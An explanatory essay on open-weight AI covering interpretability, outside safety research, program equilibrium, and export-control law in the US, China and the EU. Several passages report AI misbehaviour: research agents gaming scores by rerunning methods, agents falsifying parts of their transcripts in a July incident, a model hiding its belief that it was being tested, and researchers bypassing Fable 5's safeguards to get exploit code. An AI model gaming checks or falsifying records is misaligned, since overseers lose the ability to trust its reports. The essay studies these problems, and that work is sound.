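The inference code of a neural network describes arithmetic, such as which numbers to multiply and in what order. The same code can run an honest model or one trained to lie, because the difference is in the weights. A reviewer could check every line of the code and still not know which model it was running. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

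Understanding a network from its weights is extremely difficult, even when the network is tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and failed.

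Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of their mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

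Outsiders who study published weights can also be misled by faulty methods, and adding more people who use the same method would not correct the error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because of a statistical error, found apparent signs of social emotion. Several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

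Some researchers are much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons (a network's basic units) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, partly because a famous neuron in an old image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames that model's design and weak tools. After ordinary design improvements that kept the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

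testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on LessWrong, summarises more of Goodfire's evidence. Removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised a model's loss, a measure of its error, by only 2.9%, and automatically written explanations of neurons helped to predict their behaviour. That second result is some protection against the dead-salmon problem. testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the techniques work on their unpublished designs, but thinks at least some probably would.

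Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because they set different standards. Cammarata wants to know what each neuron does, while Hilton wants to calculate the whole network's performance from its structure, without running it on examples. Knowing what most neurons do might help an outsider find the cause of a known fault, but it would not establish that a model has no hidden faults, which is the assurance people would most want for an AGI.

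### Why repairs do not reach every copy

Outsiders can find many faults by using a model, without reading its weights. Seger and colleagues distinguish discrete bugs, such as a glitch that exposes private data, from complex safety problems, such as an ability that nobody noticed during training. They think open release helps more with complex problems than with discrete bugs. Developers can usually fix discrete bugs themselves and can pay outsiders to report them, but some complex problems appear only after someone has fine-tuned the model or connected it to other software. Many people trying different things may discover problems that a small internal team would miss.

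But the developer has no simple way to correct the faults outsiders discover. It can train the model further, but this may make another behaviour worse. If the new version is better, the developer can put it on its own servers and every customer there gets it. Anyone who downloaded the old weights, or built another model from them, keeps the fault until they choose to replace those weights.

Many users of ordinary software never install patches either, but Seger and colleagues point out that they have more incentive to update than users of AI models do. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often stops the user from doing something. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art has a reason to keep the version that allows it, and someone who uses a model for crime has a stronger reason not to update.

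Users can also undo a repair by fine-tuning the model, sometimes by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews experiments in which even harmless training examples weakened a model's safeguards, so a company might damage them while adapting the model to answer customers' questions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls open-weight models easier to study but fundamentally hard to manage. Outsiders could help develop models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but their results would be most useful before a model is released.

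### What researchers have done with open models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the job of reducing ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The models came from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Ai2 and had 2 to 7 billion parameters.

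For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one high-end chip to train the model. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests and posted the result where the other agents could see it. A monitor read the agents' code to enforce a ban on copying answers from a stronger model.

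The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only the easiest one.

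The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

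The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test and revise their ideas and the humans could not, and each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. The repairs may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. The methods passed the check because these drops were within the margin of error, but that margin was so wide that the check could detect only a collapse in ability.

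The agents sometimes cheated, most often by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best. Good tests already existed for all the faults. The study is therefore strong evidence that researchers can use public models to develop repairs for known faults, but it gives little evidence about whether they can repair faults that nobody has learned to measure.

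Goodfire's work on neurons also depended on published weights. Outside testers have used open models to check developers' safety work. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B substantially less safe as an agent than all the proprietary models it tested.

Some of the most useful tools came from a closed laboratory. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a second copy's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

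Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then published their training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) similarly released a tool for reading the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning, with a demonstration on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. A closed developer can therefore publish a safety method without releasing its best model, but outsiders need some open model to check and improve the method.

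### Whether the frontier had to be open

Different kinds of safety research need different access, as Seger and colleagues explain.

| Research | Access it usually needs |
|---|---|
| Testing a model's abilities and behaviour | Sending it requests |
| Changing its behaviour | Fine-tuning it, either directly or through a suitable interface |
| Explaining its behaviour | Reading and altering its weights and internal activity |

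Chen and colleagues had to train their models, but they did not need the best ones. The largest open model they improved had 72 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The agents that did the research were instances of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model that Chen and colleagues could use without having its weights.

The researchers ran only one experiment on a leading model, and that model was closed. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a behavioural test, against 72% for the model Anthropic eventually released. The researchers could do this because they were in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Vetted access served this research well, and a public release could have replaced it only if Anthropic had also published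 the unfinished version.

Some research needs a very capable model because smaller ones lack the behaviour being studied. Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models, so publishing those models would help little. If Cammarata is right, that is no longer true. The need may also be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An outsider who can only send requests to such a model sees less of how it reaches an answer.

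Even so, the benefit of publishing the best closed models depends on what outsiders can already study. If the best open models are about four months behind, publication would let outsiders examine models of that ability about four months sooner. Earlier access could be valuable if a model had a new and dangerous fault, but it would add little to research like that of Chen and colleagues, which uses much weaker models.

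Vetted access has its own weaknesses. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or explains models. A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model before anyone has repeated an experiment, and can choose which outsiders to admit and what they see. Seger and colleagues suggest mandatory audits, with results that go to the public or a government overseer, so that companies cannot simply pick friendly auditors.

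The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows how limited outsiders' access can be. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote, but could not question the main model involved. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed.

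A rule requiring OpenAI to publish its commercial models would not have helped, because this was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not query the model either. The investigators would have needed a right to examine that model, and OpenAI would have had to keep it available.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* also describes two shared facilities, one American and one European, that let researchers read the internal states of widely used open-weight models over the internet. This helps scientists who cannot afford the hardware to run them. A closed developer could offer similar access, but it could cut researchers off after an embarrassing result. A developer cannot do this with published weights, which is their clearest advantage for safety research.

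### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might also benefit from reading public code. Two AIs that negotiate for different owners may both do better if they cooperate, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so. If each can read the other's program, it may be able to check whether the other will keep its promise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a stable outcome between such programs a program equilibrium.

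The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. These are one player's payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect, so you do better by defecting either way. The other player reasons the same way, so you both defect and get 1 each, although you could both have had 3 by cooperating.

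Now suppose that each player writes a program to play instead, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. One player submits a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The second player has these options, among others:

| Second player's program | Its move | First program's move | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
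| An exact copy of the first program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| A program that always defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| The same program with one extra space | Defect | Defect | 1 |

The first program defects against any program except an exact copy of itself, so a second player who submits anything else earns at most 1. The second player therefore does best by submitting the copy, and the first player then has no reason to change either. Both cooperate, even though they play only once and no court enforces their agreement. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, however, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching.

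The extra space shows how fragile this arrangement is. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for a mathematical proof about each other instead of comparing text. One type defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. As long as its proofs are sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so nobody can exploit it.

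Two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". Their code ensures that they will cooperate if they find a proof of it, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this a proof of concept for cooperation where ordinary game theory predicts defection.

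The same logic can also lead programs to defect. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect sound more generous, but applying the theorem to the statement "both programs defect" shows that they will find a proof of it and defect. Critch and colleagues conclude that even a single game between fully readable programs can have a counterintuitive outcome. Publishing an AI's code in the hope that it will cooperate could therefore lead it to defect instead.

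### Why trained models cannot easily do the same

Proof-based cooperation depends on source code that specifies what a program will do. For a neural network, the proof would have to cover the weights. Researchers cannot fully explain a network with 432 parameters, so they are far from proving that one with trillions will behave as promised in every situation.

A computer can quickly check whether two files of weights are identical, but two copies of a model with the same weights may still behave differently if their owners have given them different instructions, memories or tools. A useful check would have to include all of these, and each owner would be reluctant to reveal private instructions to the other. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so even two identical systems may act differently.

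An AI would also need to know that the file it inspected was the one its counterpart was running. An owner could show a cooperative model and use another, or fine-tune the model after the inspection. Publishing the code doesn't prevent this, but trusted hardware that reports which program it is running might, if both sides believed the report.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by putting the promise in a short hand-written program outside the model. The program could, for example, hold a payment from each side and release both only when both sides had done what they promised. Other people or AIs could read and verify the program without understanding either model. But it could enforce only promises about things it controls, such as the payment, and not an AGI's promise not to build a weapon elsewhere.

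None of these arrangements requires publishing an AGI. Two owners could show their code to each other, or to an inspector they both trusted, and keep it from everyone else.

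## What national laws can reach once code is public

Export controls require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners, but they mostly exempt software that anyone can already get. Two developers in different countries may need a licence, which a government can refuse, to show each other their code privately, but they usually need no permission to post the same code online for everyone. A government that wants to control open-source AI therefore has to act before the code is published, or regulate the companies and hardware that people need to use it.

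### The exemption for published software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries, including the United States and Britain but not China, on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. Each member writes its own law, usually based on the common lists. The General Software Note in the Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts software that is "in the public domain". A matching note exempts both public-domain technology and basic scientific research.

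In copyright law, a work in the public domain has no owner, but in export control the term covers software that people can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", as HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), a guide for British universities, explains. Copyright is not such a restriction, so ordinary open-source software qualifies. The GNU Project, which develops free software, had feared that a new version of the Wassenaar Arrangement would restrict its exports, but called this a false alarm after reading the text.

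Members have copied the exemption into their own rules. The European Union's version of the software note overrides the list's software controls, according to the text on EU Monitor. The list published by Global Affairs Canada repeats the exemption for technology.

American law has much the same effect. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the Export Administration Regulations do not cover unclassified software once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. The rule does not mention model weights, but weights that anyone may download and share appear to fit it as well as source code does.

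The rule has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains controlled unless its publisher meets certain conditions. Files posted online also remain controlled if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use them directly to make a gun or its frame. The second exception could be a model for a rule on weights, because it covers ready-to-use files but not general knowledge about guns. The US government could try to add weights above some level of danger to the exceptions, but this would probably lead to a lawsuit over free speech.

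Countries can differ on when technology counts as public. Older guidance in the US Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*) stated that the export rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", so a scientist could send a paper to a foreign publisher without a licence. HEECA warns British researchers that exporting controlled technology before publication may break the law, even if they intend to publish it.

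The exemption also favours the least cautious kind of release. If a government controls exports of a certain kind of model, a developer would need a licence to share the weights privately with vetted foreign scientists, because it has not published the model. It might need no licence to release the weights to everyone, although it could never withdraw them.

For a while, American export rules explicitly distinguished between published and closed model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced closed models and excluded published weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the administration formally removed the category only in November 2026.

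### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

The American exemption stems partly from an earlier dispute about dangerous code. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

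The export rules treated paper and computer files differently. In 1994, the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption source code but refused to let the engineer Phil Karn export a floppy disk containing the same code. Zimmermann's supporters used this difference to get PGP abroad. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned printed copies of a newer version to recreate the program.

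Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but officials told him the rules required a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code as speech, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that people must get official permission before they speak.

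A federal judge agreed, and so did two of the three appeal judges who heard *Bernstein v. United States* in 1999. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. They also objected to a licensing system that gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and did not let rejected applicants go to court.

That ruling never became binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing did not take place. People could then publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government. Another appeals court did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

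The reasoning in *Bernstein* applies well to training code and hand-written systems such as OpenCog, but much less clearly to weights, which nobody can read as an explanation. The closest comparison in the encryption cases is object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and the *Bernstein* judges declined to decide whether that was speech. An advocate of open weights could answer that scientists publish weights to communicate results, and that other scientists learn by experimenting on them.

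Even if weights are speech, a court might allow the government to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could make the same argument about weights that help people break into computers.

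Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. Based on the faults that the judges found in the encryption rules, these protections could be published criteria, a deadline for officials to decide, and a right of appeal. Including them would improve a government's chances in court whether or not judges treated weights as speech.

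The practical lesson of the encryption dispute helps advocates of openness less than it may seem. The government could not stop PGP from spreading, partly because anyone with a home computer could run it. People can copy a large AI model just as easily, but they need a lot of expensive hardware to run it. Governments can therefore try to control that hardware, whereas trying to control home computers to stop PGP would have been hopeless.

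### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US government used export law to restrict access to two closed AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to selected security partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

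An order about foreigners led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the company could not check each customer's nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order restricted a hosted model for something people could already do with models outside American control. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, although it named the models so that others could repeat the comparison.

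On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the whole order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Department's letter, which said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

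Z.ai published the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in the same month. Axios described the excitement over it while officials were still debating how to release Anthropic's two models. The government could make an American company turn off a hosted model within hours, but it had no similar way to turn off copies of GLM-5.2.

The legality of the June order is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country.

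The main legal question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. Tech Policy Press makes the same point about customers abroad, since the weights stay on American servers and only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 opinion on a similar question about cloud computing, in which the Commerce Department decided that a company renting out computing power was not the exporter of what its customers made with it.

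The government could reply that access leads to distillation, in which a foreign company trains its own model on Fable's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, but the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exemption for published software. That argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had given the public access to the model rather than a copy that customers could pass on.

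A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later. The dispute showed that export law can treat the same model differently depending on how its developer shares it.

| What an American developer does | Whether export law applies |
|---|---|
| Gives private weights to a foreign company | Probably, if the government controls that kind of model |
| Hosts the model and lets foreigners use it | Disputed; the June order assumed that it did |
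| Publishes the weights for everyone | Generally not, because the weights are published software |

The developer that keeps most control over its model may therefore face more export regulation than the one that gives all control away.

### American measures against open-weight models

In July, American officials threatened to put Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. According to Uren, a source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

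The list does little to stop downloads because it restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may receive from it. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 and has still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since then. Adding other developers could make it harder for them to buy chips and software for future models, but it would not remove models that people have already downloaded.

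*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies had approved blacklisting the firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had neither listed the companies over distillation nor banned their models from general commercial use.

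Companies had campaigned against such restrictions in August. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but objected to exempting open models from duties to reduce risk, since their ordinary use also causes foreseeable harm. Export controls would be a clumsy way to impose those duties. As Just Security points out, a developer that had to check every customer could no longer offer open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

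Congress has concentrated on what the government itself uses. A bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would prohibit federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models from a list of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, along with derivatives made by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging those models. Neither measure had become law when Zhou wrote.

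Derivatives would be hard to police. A supplier could fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and build it into an accounting program, and the agency that bought the program might never find out. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The report's recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, and punishing illicit distillation.

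The committee compares Chinese models to Huawei telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to have it removed. The comparison is fair as a warning about dependence, but a company can download a model without buying anything, while the carriers had to buy physical equipment from a seller, and inspectors could find it on a mast.

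The administration has also begun to influence American releases. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. By October the administration had a more general framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A secret framework has some of the faults that the *Bernstein* judges criticised, but a company that complies voluntarily may never challenge it in court.

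### Controlling chips instead of copies

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something that many people need and few can supply. Advanced chips fit this description much better than published weights, which anyone with a copy can supply to others.

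The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could get around limits on chip shipments by renting chips in other countries' data centres. Under a new Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

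The rule avoids the June order's legal problem by regulating the shipment of chips, which is clearly an export, rather than treating the rental of a computer as one. Its restrictions depend on how the buyer will use the chips and also cover later changes of use, so a data centre cannot import chips for a local bank and then freely rent them to a Chinese AI company. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

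The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would take over a year to perform 10^25 operations, roughly the amount of training at which European law presumes a model to be especially risky. A Chinese developer would need far more chips than the threshold allows to train a frontier model quickly in one place.

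The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if restrictions cut off all its access to computing abroad. That would slow the release of new open models, good and bad, but it would not limit the use of Kimi K3, which people have already downloaded.

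Some critics would abandon export controls altogether. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that these controls fail to achieve their aims and cause serious unintended harms, and that the firms providing access to models are often better placed to prevent misuse. Controls on chips are more likely to work than controls on published files, but they restrict harmless uses along with harmful ones, because a Chinese hospital's model needs the same hardware as a Chinese hacking tool.

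### China's draft controls

A Chinese developer can publish a model only if its government tolerates the release. The China scholar Graham Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. It follows that officials did not see the release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Webster thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on people to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise to keep releasing weights. But he also asked for security, controllability and measures against loss of control.

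China gains a good deal from open models. They put Chinese technology into businesses around the world, attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercut expensive American products. Publishing weights also helps companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop their release. The best models are expensive to run, and the state already watches the platforms a dissident would need to reach the public. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

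Two months later, on 16 October, the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and listed preventing misuse among its aims. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

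The Chinese draft and the American approach are almost opposites. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which is what the June order restricted. Both the draft and American law exempt models that are already public. Under the draft, however, a developer would apparently need a licence to publish a new model that uses a listed technology, while American law generally requires no licence.

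The effect of the "simplified" licence depends on whether officials can refuse an application because a model is too dangerous. If they can, China will be able to block an open release before publication, the only time it can be prevented. If officials instead approve every application within days, the licence will be little more than a record of who published what. The draft allows either reading, which fits Webster's view that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not settled how to combine them.

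### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates developers' conduct instead of exports. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

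Article 53 excuses open-source developers from the first two duties, on the reasoning that anyone can examine what they have published. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. This test is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it lets the developer keep its training code private and only summarise its data.

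The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not count a licence as open-source if it restricts use once a company passes a certain size. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 includes a security review for some very large companies, so it probably would not qualify. Z.ai might argue that the review is there for safety.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

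Compute is only a rough measure of danger. A common estimate of training compute is 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Beam, an American open-weight model released by Reflection AI in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, according to Zhou. It would reach 10^25 operations only after training on about 72 trillion tokens. A very large but efficient model could therefore stay below the threshold, unless the Commission designated it.

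The EU AI Act can influence a release before it happens, because a developer that publishes a dangerous model without assessing it risks a large fine. The Act is much weaker afterwards. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model with systemic risk, but the company cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. The duties for model developers also would not usually pass to someone who removes the safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only after using more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

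| | Foreigners use a hosted model | A developer publishes new weights | People share weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The June order required a licence for two models, then ended | Generally no export licence | Generally outside export law |
| China (October draft) | Not covered | Simplified licence for listed technologies | Exempt |
| European Union (AI Act) | The developer has duties if it offers the model in the EU | Fewer duties, unless the model has systemic risk | The developer still has duties but cannot retrieve copies |

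### Who can still be regulated

The developer is the most useful target before release, since it has the only copies and knows most about the model. A government can require it to run tests, secure the weights or delay release, but only if the developer is within its jurisdiction. The United States has direct legal authority over Anthropic, but it can influence Z.ai mainly by restricting its access to chips and making threats. The EU has a little more influence over foreign developers that want to sell to Europeans, because it can fine them or exclude their services.

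After release, the companies that host a model can exercise some of the control its developer has lost. A host can filter requests, keep records and ban customers, even if the model's own safeguards are gone. This matters most for the largest models, because most people who want to use one will pay a host. Even at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Eighteen H100s could barely hold them, with little memory left to run the model.

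A government could also order websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, to remove a model. Casual users might not look further, but copies would remain on file-sharing networks, as they did with LLaMA, so the order would do little to stop determined criminals.

A criminal can also avoid a model host by renting bare servers from a cloud provider and installing the model there. The provider sees how much computing power the customer uses but not what the customer asks the model. A law could make providers check the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run a very large model. This would help investigators after an attack, but it would burden many honest customers. Criminals could also evade the check by using stolen identities or providers in other countries.

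Few companies sell AI chips, and a government can inspect their shipments. Controls on chip sales mainly affect who can train the next model or run many copies of a current one. They take effect slowly because the chips people already own keep working.

Users remain subject to ordinary law. Hacking a hospital is a crime whichever model the hacker used, and a government can ban its own agencies from using a model it distrusts. But punishment depends on finding the person responsible, and it cannot undo a catastrophe.

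Governments can usefully regulate hosts, cloud providers and chip sellers only while capable models need specialised hardware. If developers learn to build an AGI that runs on the computers people already have, a government that did not act before publication could do little except pursue individual users, much as American prosecutors pursued Zimmermann.

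## What public code does to international agreement

Governments could agree on rules for AGI more easily if only a few countries were able to build it. In 2020, most AGI projects were in the United States and allied countries, which Fitzgerald and colleagues thought could make international policy much easier to establish. Open code works against this, because people anywhere can take up the research, whether or not their government has signed an agreement. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much compute an AGI needs and who owns that compute.

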